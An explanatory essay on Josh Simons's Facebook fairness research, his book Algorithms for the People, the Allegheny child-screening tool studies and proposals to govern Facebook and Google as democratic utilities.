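# Josh Simons's Algorithms for the People and Labour Together's AI policy

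## Simons's research at Facebook and move to Labour Together, 2018–2022

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour politician. He worked on artificial intelligence at Facebook while studying at Harvard, and ran the think tank Labour Together from 2022 to 2024. He was then MP for Makerfield until 2026 and served as a minister for a few months. In *Algorithms for the People* (2023), Simons argues that prediction is political because the people who design and use a predictive system make choices that shape its effects. He concludes that citizens should govern those choices through public institutions.

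Labour Together is a think tank close to the Labour Party's leadership under Keir Starmer, who was prime minister from 2024 to 2026. In a 2024 profile for the New Statesman magazine, *What does Labour Together want?*, Eaton traces the group to 9 June 2015, when John Clarke, formerly of the left-conservative group Blue Labour, incorporated it as Common Good Labour. Jeremy Corbyn, the left-winger whose hold on the party the group later worked to end, became leader that September. The MP Jon Cruddas, one of the founders, told Eaton that they wanted to renew the party's ideas, get MPs from rival factions talking and keep the party in one piece. By November 2015 Cruddas and two other MPs, Lisa Nandy and Steve Reed, had formed a steering committee, according to the New Statesman (2023). Labour Together's *who we are* page gives a simpler account, crediting a group of MPs, including Rachel Reeves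 and Wes Streeting, with building it to make Labour electable again.

Labour Together's purpose shifted in 2017, when Morgan McSweeney became director. Under McSweeney, the group planned how to take the Labour Party back from the left at the next leadership election, which Keir Starmer won in April 2020. By 2024, Labour Together was paying for staff in the offices of several of Starmer's shadow ministers.

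### A paid researcher inside the company

Simons worked part-time as a visiting research scientist on Facebook's Responsible AI team between 2018 and 2022, while studying for a doctorate in political theory at Harvard and then holding a fellowship there. Accounts of the work differ slightly in how important they make it sound. According to a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he tried to improve how Facebook made difficult decisions about designing and deploying machine learning. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, says he helped put in place processes for building such systems responsibly, and a University of Oxford notice for a 2025 talk says he helped develop the company's AI ethics strategy. None of these accounts says he had authority over a product.

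Simons's doctoral thesis dealt with mostly the same issues from outside Facebook. It began with a critique of American discrimination law as too narrow, moved on to proposals for regulating technology companies' power over speech, and ended with the stakes for democracy. Simons later turned it into the book.

This arrangement created a conflict of interest, which Simons declared. In 2020 he and Dipayan Ghosh, a former privacy adviser at Facebook, published *Utilities for democracy* with the Brookings Institution in Washington, arguing that governments should regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities. According to the paper's disclosure, Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook, the views were the authors' own, and Facebook had no role in producing or reviewing the work. The disclosure also lists unrestricted funding to Brookings from both Facebook and Google. The paper's argument did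 not obviously favour Facebook, but the consultancy might have influenced what Simons left out, and outsiders cannot check that.

### How a predictive tool is made

Machine learning systems find patterns in past data and use them to make predictions about new cases. A predictive tool is a machine learning system whose output, such as a risk score or a ranking, informs a decision. People make choices at every stage of building such a tool.

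Developers start by choosing the outcome to predict. They often can't measure what an institution cares about, so they choose a measurable proxy. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) cites a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black patients tended to have lower costs than white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm disadvantaged them.

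The training data, the past cases from which the system learns, come next. The system will tend to do badly on kinds of people who are scarce in the data. IBM's software for classifying faces by gender performed poorly on dark-skinned women until the company retrained it on more representative pictures, which reportedly cut the error rate for that group almost tenfold.

The trained system gives each new case a score, often an estimated probability. The score doesn't determine a decision until somebody sets a threshold above which the institution acts, for example by treating the patient or removing the post.

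Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and Bakalar and colleagues use hypothetical patients who may have cancer to show how the errors trade off. A doctor can sort these patients into four bands of risk but cannot tell who within a band is ill.

| Chance of cancer in the band | Women: healthy / ill | Men: healthy / ill | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | Don't treat |
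| 16% | 5 / 1 | 10 / 2 | Don't treat |
| 25% | 6 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Treat |
| 50% | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | Treat |

Suppose the doctor judges a missed cancer to be four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. In the 25% band, treating all eight women means six needless treatments, a total harm of 6. Treating none means two missed cancers at 4 each, a total harm of 8, so the doctor treats. In the 16% band, treating everyone does a harm of 5 and treating no one does a harm of 4, so the doctor doesn't treat. In general, if a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), the point at which acting and waiting have equal expected harm. When *c* is 4, the threshold is 20%.

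The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, which here is 9 of 34 women (26%) and 7 of 32 men (22%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway. The doctor treats 11 of the 25 healthy women (44%) but only 6 of the 25 healthy men (24%), and misses cancer in 22% of the ill women and 43% of the ill men. The error rates differ even though the doctor applied one rule with one set of costs to everybody, because the two groups are spread differently across the bands.

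### *Fairness on the Ground*

Much of the computer science literature treats unequal error rates like these as unfair and in need of correction. Bakalar and colleagues, writing as Facebook employees and researchers, mostly disagree. The paper lists its sixteen authors alphabetically, Simons among them, so it is good evidence of the method he worked with but not of which ideas were his.

The paper's main step is to separate a question of values from a question of fact. The first is how a system should trade off the interests of the people it affects, and the second is whether the system makes that trade-off in practice for every group. The paper places the first question at the levels of "product" (what the system is for) and "policy" (the rules it enforces). It places the second at the level of "implementation", which it sets out to measure.

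Their running example is a filter that removes bullying posts, where a false positive takes down an acceptable post and a false negative leaves bullying up. Suppose the company decides that each kind of error is equally bad whichever group it affects. The filter should then remove posts from both groups at the same probability of bullying, even if one group bullies more. They call this probability the implied threshold. It can differ from the score at which the filter acts, because a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of bullying.

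To estimate what share of posts at the cut-off really are bullying, the researchers look at posts that scored close to it. A simple average would be too low, because bullying is rare and low-scoring posts outnumber high-scoring ones in the sample. So they fit a line through the nearby posts, giving the closest ones the most weight, and take its value at the cut-off. A significant difference in this value between two groups indicates that the filter gives more weight to one group's errors than to the other's.

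The method also works in reverse. If the doctor treated men in the top three bands and women only in the top two, the cut-offs would imply that a missed cancer was five times as bad as a false alarm for men and three times as bad for women. The doctor may believe that, but if not, there is a mistake somewhere.

Human labellers are harder to measure, and they matter a good deal, because their judgements both remove posts directly and train the filter. Nobody can look up the threshold in a labeller's head. The authors infer it with signal detection theory, a model that psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Each post leaves the labeller with an impression of how bad it is. Acceptable posts give impressions spread in a bell curve, bullying posts give a second curve a distance *d′* further up, and the labeller flags anything beyond a private cut-off *t*. An expert judges a sample of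 the same posts, and the expert's answers count as the truth. The labellers' two error rates against those answers are enough to work out *t* and *d′*. With φ, the share of posts that really are bullying, the relative cost that the labellers are in effect placing on a missed case is:

*c* = ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(*d′*²/2 − *t* × *d′*)

This can detect differences between groups that an audit of error rates would miss. In an invented example, labellers wrongly flag 5% of acceptable posts and miss 20% of bullying posts in each of two groups, but bullying makes up 10% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's. The formula gives a *c* of about 3.3 for the first group and 7 for the second. The labellers' implied threshold for flagging a post is therefore about a 23% chance of bullying for the first group and 12.5% for the second.

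The main argument against equalising error rates is that it usually means being more lenient to the group with the higher base rate, as though bullying from that group did less harm. The paper also raises a practical objection. A group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate however its borderline posts are treated, and bad actors could flood a platform with obvious abuse to win leniency for the rest of their posts.

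I find the argument persuasive as far as it goes, but it is conditional.

The case for equal thresholds depends on a judgment that errors are equally harmful across groups, which the authors accept can be false. In criminal justice, they suggest, designers might treat a false positive as worse for people whom the justice system will later punish more harshly for having a record. The method also needs reliable labels and data on group membership. Platforms rarely collect users' race or religion, and the authors admit that they sometimes lacked the data to check certain groups. They explain how they would test a system, using hypothetical patients and an illustrative bullying filter, but they report no results for any Facebook product.

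The authors deliberately leave a bigger gap by declining to say what counts as bullying, which groups deserve protection, and how many wrongful removals to accept to avoid missing one case of harassment. They want experts and affected people to have a say, but they leave the decisions to the company, where policy staff fix bad rules and product leaders reconsider bad goals. A team could carry out every measurement perfectly and still enforce a trade-off that the public had never seen or agreed to. Once the value judgements are separated from the engineering, it is hard to see why the engineers' employers should make them. Simons's book uses an ideal of political equality to address that question.

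### The warnings and the verdicts

Simons has since said that he repeatedly warned Meta, Facebook's parent company, about the addictive risks of its technology to children. He also gave sworn evidence out of court for a Los Angeles lawsuit over social media addiction. After the verdict in March 2026, he told a BBC podcast that he had quit because the company was not following his team's recommendations, according to City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP*. He concluded that "they weren't serious" because engagement and revenue mattered more. He said that building AI to maximise clicks, likes and angry faces amounts to designing it to addict people. This complaint is about the product's goal, which a comparison of thresholds would not reveal. His account is also one participant's recollection, given years later and just after a jury had ruled against the company.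 City AM had asked Meta for comment and printed no reply to Simons's account.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), jurors found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. They awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The article does not mention Simons, and the findings it reports do not concern the Responsible AI team's advice.

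Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026. Google said YouTube would appeal too.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The case rested on state consumer protection law, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), and the penalty was $375 million. Meta said it would also appeal that verdict. In August a judge ordered it to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram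 and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement, which is not a finding of fault, ended a separate trial.

### Back to Labour

Simons became director of Labour Together in October 2022. He had previously worked for the party as a policy adviser in Corbyn's office from autumn 2015, but resigned after seven months over what he called its "persistent failure" to confront antisemitism. In the 2024 interview with Eaton, he said he returned because Starmer had promised to root out that antisemitism. The profile does not mention the frustration with Meta that he described in 2026, but he may have had different reasons for leaving Meta and for joining Labour Together.

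Simons's new job was largely to build an organisation. Labour Together had one member of staff when he arrived and 34 by spring 2024. In the year to late March 2024 it took in £1.74 million, up from £165,000 the year before. It also stopped keeping any distance from Starmer. Critics from Blue Labour thought it had become less intellectually ambitious, and Cruddas complained that it had lost its places for internal debate. Simons published *Algorithms for the People* in 2023, while running the think tank. When Eaton asked what defined Labour Together's politics, Simons emphasised living costs, migration and border control, and crime and anti-social behaviour.

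## The book on prediction, discrimination and political equality

The Facebook researchers left it to the company to decide how a predictive tool should trade off people's interests. *Algorithms for the People* disputes leaving that decision to the company. Its first four chapters, about ninety pages, move from the politics of machine learning through fairness and discrimination to political equality, Simons's guiding ideal and the title of the fourth chapter.

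Simons is more interested in algorithms that are biased without a prejudiced engineer or a faulty dataset, the causes people often look for. In *A More Equal Future?*, a paper drawn from the book, Simons and Frankel (2022) imagine a social media company that shows users the job adverts they are most likely to click. Women click more on short-term service and administrative jobs, men click more on longer-term manual jobs, and the jobs women click on pay less. The system learns this pattern and repeats it by showing women more of the low-paid adverts. Women click on some of these, which gives the system more evidence for showing them such adverts.

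Nobody at the company wanted this, but the engineers chose to predict clicks, which is good for advertising revenue, and that choice favoured some users' interests over others'. Simons and Frankel argue that there may be no neutral option in such a case, because the company can either build a system that narrows the gap or accept one that passes it on. According to New America's *Joshua Simons*, a profile from his 2019 fellowship there, he was looking for a similar effect in India, where he thought machine learning for welfare and credit unintentionally discriminated against the scheduled castes.

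### Why a fairness measure can't settle the matter

Testing a tool for fairness and fixing it if it fails is difficult because reasonable tests of fairness conflict. For example, suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people, with a base rate of 50% in the first group and 20% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
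| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of true cases caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

In each group, the tool catches the same share of true cases and its flags are equally reliable. But among people for whom the outcome won't occur, members of the first group are four times as likely to get a flag.

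This follows from the base rates. Call the base rate *b*, the share of true cases caught *c*, and the share of flags that are right *p*. In a group of *N* people the tool makes *c* × *b* × *N* right flags, and (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong flags for every right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *b*) × *N* people without the outcome gives:

false positive rate = *c* × (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)

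Here *c* and *p* are the same for both groups, but *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1 for the first group and 1/4 for the second, so the false positive rates must differ by a factor of four.

If the designer lowers the first group's false alarm rate to 10%, the tool can make only 50 wrong flags in that group. For 60% of its flags to still be right, it can make only 75 right ones, so it catches 15% of the first group's true cases against 60% of the second's. If it somehow still catches 300 cases, 86% of its flags in the first group are right, and a flag no longer means the same thing for both groups. Raising the second group's rate to 40% instead would mean 320 wrong flags, and even if the tool caught all 200 true cases, only 38% of its flags would be right. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false alarms.

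The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites COMPAS, which American law enforcement uses to predict crime, as an example of how a flag can be equally reliable across races and still produce unequal false alarms. It reports that the tool wrongly flags 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white ones. Requiring equal impact can also cause harm. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, points out that if men reoffend more than women, such a requirement could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

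A designer can use the formula to work out the downsides of each choice, but not to decide who should bear them. The equal thresholds that Simons and his Facebook colleagues favoured also require that judgement. Nothing in the formula accounts for where the base rates came from, and a tool can be quite accurate in predicting outcomes that are unjust.

### Blindness to difference

Simons and Frankel find two principles in American discrimination law. *Anti-classification* treats a person's race or sex as irrelevant to decisions such as hiring and lending, and so forbids anyone to use it. *Anti-subordination* holds that the law exists to stop decisions from keeping one social group under the power of another, whether or not anyone intends it.

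A shop sign banning Black customers is wrong on both the anti-classification and anti-subordination views. A literacy requirement for a job is harder to judge, because the first view depends on whether the employer is using literacy as a disguise for race, and the second on how the requirement affects the people it shuts out.

In the job-advert case the principles conflict. The engineers find that the best way to narrow the gap is to include gender in the model, so that it can adjust for the pattern in the old clicks. The company's lawyers say US law prohibits this. If the engineers leave gender out, the model can still reproduce the pattern through other features that correlate with gender. Simons and Frankel think American courts have moved steadily towards anti-classification over the past half century, and British courts less so.

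Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller (2021), in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, explored this conflict through a hypothetical discrimination suit against Facebook, where Simons was then a researcher. When an outcome is unevenly distributed across racial groups, they argue, using a model of it to advance racial justice will often require deliberately taking race into account. A legal rule of blindness may therefore block the remedy. They describe three options for policy:

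- Under the status quo, the law insists on blindness, and institutions may build models that compound existing disadvantage.
- Under an industry-led approach, the law permits institutions to use protected characteristics to reduce unequal outcomes, but only in a narrow set of domains.
- Under a government-led approach, institutions have a positive duty to consider how best to advance equal outcomes, and may use protected characteristics to do it.

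The industry-led approach would give a willing company legal cover and leave an unwilling one alone. Simons's later proposals follow the government-led approach.

There is a respectable case for blindness. A ban on using race is easy to state and fairly easy to check, and it doesn't require trusting a company's account of its intentions. Simons and Frankel acknowledge in a note that some legal scholars also think racial classifications are divisive in themselves. Their proposal partly addresses these concerns by letting institutions use a protected characteristic only on behalf of the disadvantaged group, and only with strong evidence that doing so would reduce inequality.

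Existing law may also reach further than the hypothetical suit suggests. A court in Washington, D.C. has allowed a real case over racial segregation on Facebook and Instagram to proceed, building on doctrine from the era of the Freedom Riders, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. Whether a company is liable for a discriminatory system is a separate question from whether it may use race to fix one.

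### Political equality and the AI Equality Act

No tool can remove every inequality, so anti-subordination needs a way to decide which ones matter. Simons's answer is political equality, the ideal that citizens should be able to govern their common life as equals, free from domination. He and Frankel draw much of this idea from the political theorist Danielle Allen, who argues that economic and social injustice can weaken people's power as citizens even when everyone can vote.

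The paper applies this to the job adverts. Women who don't hear about better jobs earn less and may lose access to benefits such as healthcare. Over time they might vote less, take less part in public debate, and lose influence over local decisions, which then go against them. This is plausible, but it is a supposition about an imaginary city, and the paper doesn't measure any of these effects.

The ideal does help to rank cases. Simons and Frankel say that a baker who refuses to sell a gay couple a wedding cake may be doing something egregious without obviously threatening anyone's standing as a citizen, whereas discrimination in housing or job information can threaten it. The strictest duties should fall on institutions, public or private, that control something people need in order to live as equals. A mortgage lender or a social network that shows housing adverts would therefore have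 heavier duties than a website that recommends sofas. The disadvantaged group can also be defined by something other than race. If people are shut out because of where they live, a designer might legitimately take that into account.

Simons deliberately leaves the rest open. He argues that the public should constantly debate which inequalities threaten political equality, and his book calls the ideal itself "political all the way down" (quoted in Boston Review, 2024). That is a reasonable position for a democratic theorist, but it gives little help to a lender who needs to know what the law requires before facing a lawsuit.

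The AI Equality Act, one of the book's two main proposals along with democratic utilities, is meant to turn the ideal into law. Institutions that use predictive tools would have to show that they had made reasonable efforts not to compound social inequalities and, in some contexts, to reduce them. The paper with Frankel describes these positive duties in detail but doesn't use the Act's name.

The duties would bind government agencies and private companies in defined sectors. Each would have to evaluate how a system affects different groups, compare alternative designs, and take reasonable steps to address the disparities it found. If an agency or company used race or gender to do this, with a strong basis in evidence, the law would presume that it hadn't discriminated. The ban on direct discrimination would remain, but as a narrower part of the wider duty.

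Enforcement would shift from courts judging a system afterwards to institutions assessing it in advance under a regulator's supervision. Congress could give new powers to existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, or create an "AI Platform Agency". The regulator could demand equality impact assessments, check them against the underlying data, and use fines or tax breaks as incentives. Large lenders, credit agencies and companies like Facebook and Google might have to assess every major system and submit the results periodically. A start-up might only have to do an annual evaluation and keep it on file.

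Britain already has a similar duty for public bodies, which must give "due regard" to advancing equality of opportunity under the Equality Act 2010. Simons and Frankel would go well beyond that, above all by extending such duties to private companies. They also compare their proposal to health warnings on cigarettes, which is a little generous because compliance would be much harder to check. An inspector can see whether a packet carries a warning, but not so easily whether a company has taken reasonable steps to consider how best to advance equality, especially as Simons and Frankel decline to define the precise content of the duties. A company could also consider the matter carefully and file its assessment but change very little.

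### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

To show the stakes, the book draws on the writer Virginia Eubanks's account of a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how it works. State law requires the county to investigate reports of child abuse. For the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Before the tool, screeners could look up a family in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found and never learned what became of the families.

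The screener now reads the allegation and the family's history before running the tool. The tool scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, using child welfare, court, jail and birth records, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score. If that score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The family is then investigated by default, and a supervisor must explicitly approve screening it out. A low-risk notice recommends against investigating some families with low scores and older children, but staff can ignore it without special approval. The investigators who visit homes don't see the score.

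Choosing what the score measures is the sort of decision that Simons calls political. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. In a review of the research, the department (2024) states more exactly that the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Removal depends on caseworkers and judges as well as on parents, so any bias in past removals affects the prediction.

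Simons asks what the county loses when such a tool displaces a caseworker. The caseworker he imagines has empathy and contextual knowledge, and has studied the history of racism in American welfare. The reviewer in Boston Review finds this portrait too kind because real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and unconscious biases. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts has described the child welfare system as "benevolent terror". The reviewer argues that Simons makes the old arrangement look natural and hides its politics by comparing the tool with an ideal person. In the reviewer's view, decisions about which families to investigate always had high stakes, and the tool only makes those stakes visible.

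The reviewer is right about the caseworker. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues still find a gap of 6.4 points after allowing for the type of allegation, the children's ages and the score the tool would have given. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Pulitzer Center, that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

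The claim that the tool only reveals the stakes is less convincing. The tool does make decisions easier to audit, because researchers could recalculate scores for reports going back to 2013, which nobody can do with a screener's hunch. But the county can now also apply a single default to every high-scoring family, so a badly chosen cut-off affects the whole county, not just the calls that one biased screener takes. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the score.

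### Did the tool or its users narrow the racial gap?

The studies seem to contradict one another, largely because they compare different things. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. The percentages below are shares of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, or would have investigated had it followed the tool.

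| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

On these figures, the tool would have widened the gap if the staff had not limited its effect. The size of the effect depends on where the hypothetical county sets its cut-off. The 17.9-point figure assumes the county investigates every child with a high score, 58% of the total, which is more than the staff investigated. If it investigated only the children whose scores put them in the tool's mandatory category, the gap would be 11.7 points, still wider than the one the staff produced.

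The study also shows that some of these numbers are sensitive to errors in the data. After the county supplied corrected data, the racial findings barely changed, but an earlier result that the tool alone was more accurate than the staff reversed. Stapleton and colleagues stopped drawing any conclusion about which was more accurate.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone comparison as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's introduction, to test whether the racial gap changed. It narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the highest scores, where investigation is usually the default, it narrowed by 6 points. The gap in removals of children within three months fell by about half, although that result is only weakly significant in the version with a control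 group.

This design works only if Black and white families' investigation rates would otherwise have followed similar trends. The earlier data are consistent with that. However, the overall effect was largest in the first year and then partly faded, although it lasted among the high-scoring reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to build the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

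The two studies found similar gaps with the tool in use. Subtracting 3.3 from 10.9 leaves 7.6 points, close to Stapleton and colleagues' 7.1. They differ mainly on how large the gap was beforehand, but for that they use different periods, and one counts reports while the other counts children. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers found no "large or consistent" racial differences in the tool's effects, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). Staff with the tool seem fairly likely to have done no worse on race than staff without it, and probably did somewhat better. Both groups did better than the tool would have done alone.

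A randomised trial in Colorado supports the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random subset of 4,681 reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose cases came with a score, and the teams investigated low-scoring Black children less often. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the racial result is shaky. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score probably did better than the tool would have alone.

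Workers in Colorado were free to ignore the score, and the racial gap narrowed among low-scoring children. In Allegheny, with its high-risk default, the gap narrowed mostly among the highest-scoring children. This supports Simons's claim that the effects of a predictive tool depend on how people design and use it, but it doesn't support his choice of caseworker.

However, a narrower gap isn't automatically good for Black children. An investigation can intrude on a family or protect a child, so it isn't obvious whether a positive duty should mean more investigations or fewer. Rittenhouse and colleagues try to address this by counting cases that the county didn't investigate and in which the child entered foster care within six months. The rate of such cases fell by 11% for reports involving Black children and 22% for those involving white children. That is encouraging, but foster care is an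 imperfect sign that the first decision was wrong.

The county's web page still described the tool as in use in October 2026. A lawsuit may put it under closer scrutiny. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, an intellectually disabled couple, are suing the county and six of its staff over the removal of their infant daughter in 2021, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals, reports that by April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. The Hackneys' lawyers say a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. If so, the caseworker had learned of a score that, under the county's procedure, they shouldn't have seen.

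The AI Equality Act would probably not have helped the families much. Allegheny had already consulted the community, commissioned an ethical review and paid for two outside evaluations, which is much of what an equality impact assessment would involve. The duties in the 2022 paper are owed to a regulator and would not by themselves let a family see or contest its score.

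## The book on governing Facebook and Google as democratic utilities

The AI Equality Act deals with predictive tools that worsen inequality between groups. The second half of *Algorithms for the People* is about who should control Facebook's news feed and Google's search, which affect what whole countries read and argue about. Simons first worked out an answer in *Utilities for democracy*, the 2020 Brookings paper he wrote with Dipayan Ghosh while working as a paid consultant to Facebook.

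### How ranking shapes public debate

In one Google search for "home", nearly 24 billion web pages were available to return. Google ranks pages by their estimated relevance to the search. One input is PageRank, an algorithm that treats a link to a page as a sort of endorsement and considers both the number and quality of the links.

Facebook had about 1,500 posts it could show an average user at any moment. It ranked them by combining the predictions of hundreds of models, each of which predicted something specific, such as the chance that the user would click on, like or share a post. Facebook used other models to identify probable hate speech or misinformation, which it pushed far down the feed.

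Position matters because few people look far down a list. Simons and Ghosh cite a study in which 95% of search traffic went to the first page of results, and 33% to the first result alone. They compare the two companies to a newspaper editor choosing the front page, but editors at reputable papers have professional standards to follow, while the companies write their own.

People disagree about what those standards should be. During the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, Twitter hid a post by Donald Trump for "glorifying violence", while Facebook left it up. Simons and Ghosh object that Facebook could impose its answer without having to represent anyone who disagreed. They don't say which company was right.

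The paper's claim that, by one measure, over 70% of all internet traffic goes through sites owned by the two companies is shaky. Its endnote traces the figure to a blogger's analysis of one analytics firm's network. Klikauer reports in *Review of Josh Simons’ Book “Algorithms for the People”* that the book repeats the figure. Aytac writes in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* that the companies supplied about 70% of news websites' external traffic in 2017, which is a narrower figure but enough for an argument about public debate.

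### From public utility to democratic utility

A public utility is a private company that the law places under special duties because society depends on its service. Simons and Ghosh revive an older test that is looser than the usual idea of a natural monopoly, such as a railway that nobody would sensibly build twice. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois regulate what warehouses charged for storing grain, because the business was "affected with a public interest". By 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark was counting flood prevention, radio and public health as utilities.

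On this test, Facebook doesn't have to be a natural monopoly, and the paper takes no firm position on whether it is. Ghosh was less cautious in *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities?"* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), where he called Facebook "a dominant monopoly" with as much as 90% of some markets. The looser test avoids a long argument about how to define the market for a free service, but Clark's list shows how broadly it could apply. A big newspaper also shapes public debate, and few people would want the state to regulate one as a utility.

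The paper proposes four duties, which would probably need federal legislation:

- The companies would have to respect public values such as equal access, non-discrimination and privacy. They could no longer distribute job adverts with a click model that repeats old inequalities.
- They would have to explain to citizens what their main algorithms are for and publish summary figures on the results. Regulators could ask for more, including the training data and the outcomes that the models predict.
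- They would have to put a firewall between the advertising business and the governance of public debate, as newspapers do between advertising and editorial decisions.
- Where people disagree about what the public interest is, they would have to experiment with ways for citizens to help decide.

In the book, Simons says the companies have *infrastructural power*, which comes from controlling a system that others depend on for their shared life. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman uses the same term for Google, Facebook and Amazon in a talk, *Databite No. 105*. In a passage that Klikauer quotes, Simons describes this power as "subject to neither meaningful economic competition nor effective democratic oversight".

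The book also explains more fully why an ordinary regulator would be inadequate. People broadly agree that a railway should carry passengers efficiently and fairly, but they disagree about what a news feed should promote. A regulator that decided this would influence how citizens hear about the government that appointed it. Aytac compares this to a defendant choosing the jury. According to Boston Review, Simons thinks that handing control to state-appointed regulators would threaten political equality too severely.

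Simons's alternative is the *democratic utility*, in which citizens as well as regulators help govern the company. The state still has a role through the proposed AI Platforms Agency, which *Book Review* (Arif, 2023) lists among the book's oversight mechanisms. Somebody would also have to organise the citizens' meetings and choose their questions, and a government that wanted to influence the feed could try to do so at that stage.

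### An illustration: changing the news feed

Suppose Facebook scores each post by adding up its predictions of likes, comments and shares, counting a like or a comment as 1 and a share as 5. It now wants to count a comment as 5. The table shows how the change would affect two posts, using invented numbers and far fewer inputs than a real feed has.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score now | Score after the change |
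|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper's report on the council budget | 10% | 2% | 6% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Angry post about parking | 5% | 15% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The angry post now ranks above the budget report, although neither the posts nor the predictions have changed. Changes to real platforms can also have large effects. Aytac notes that in 2016 Facebook gave friends and family priority over publishers, and news outlets became much less visible.

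At present the company can make such a change by itself. In a democratic utility, the firewall would first stop the advertising side from ordering the change or judging the feed team by advertising sales. The advertising side might still like the change, because people who argue in the comments stay longer and see more adverts. The feed team would need another reason to make it, perhaps that comments show which posts people care about, although its members would still know that their wages came from advertising.

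The company would then explain the purpose of the change and publish some results, such as how much local news people saw during a trial. It wouldn't have to release its source code. The regulator could check the company's claims against the underlying data.

Next, a citizen jury would hear evidence and consider whether comments are a good guide to what people should see. The jurors could decide that the feed shouldn't reward quarrels, or that local news should keep a minimum share of views, and leave the engineers to find weights that achieve it. They couldn't sensibly set the weight themselves, because the weight at which the order flips depends on the pair of posts. In the table, it flips when a comment counts for about 1.9 likes.

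Simons and Ghosh also suggest monthly "mini-publics", in which citizens would discuss an agenda agreed by federal regulators and company executives. Recordings would be public. Citizens might raise complaints about disappearing local news there before anyone convened a jury. The book also proposes citizens' assemblies and changes to corporate decision-making.

The executives would then have to respond, but the Brookings paper doesn't settle whether they could overrule the jury. This is a big gap, because a jury they could overrule would only be consulted, while a binding one would give citizens partial control of a private company.

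Finally, the decision would come up for review, and a later jury could look at six months of results and reverse the change. In his closing argument, as Boston Review recounts it, Simons cares less about which values a tool serves at a given moment than about having a process for continually questioning them.

The proposed system also has a problem of scale. The paper cites 2.45 billion active Facebook users, most of them outside the United States, but proposes American legislation. Unless Facebook ran a separate ranking for each country, an American jury could decide what Indians or Kenyans see.

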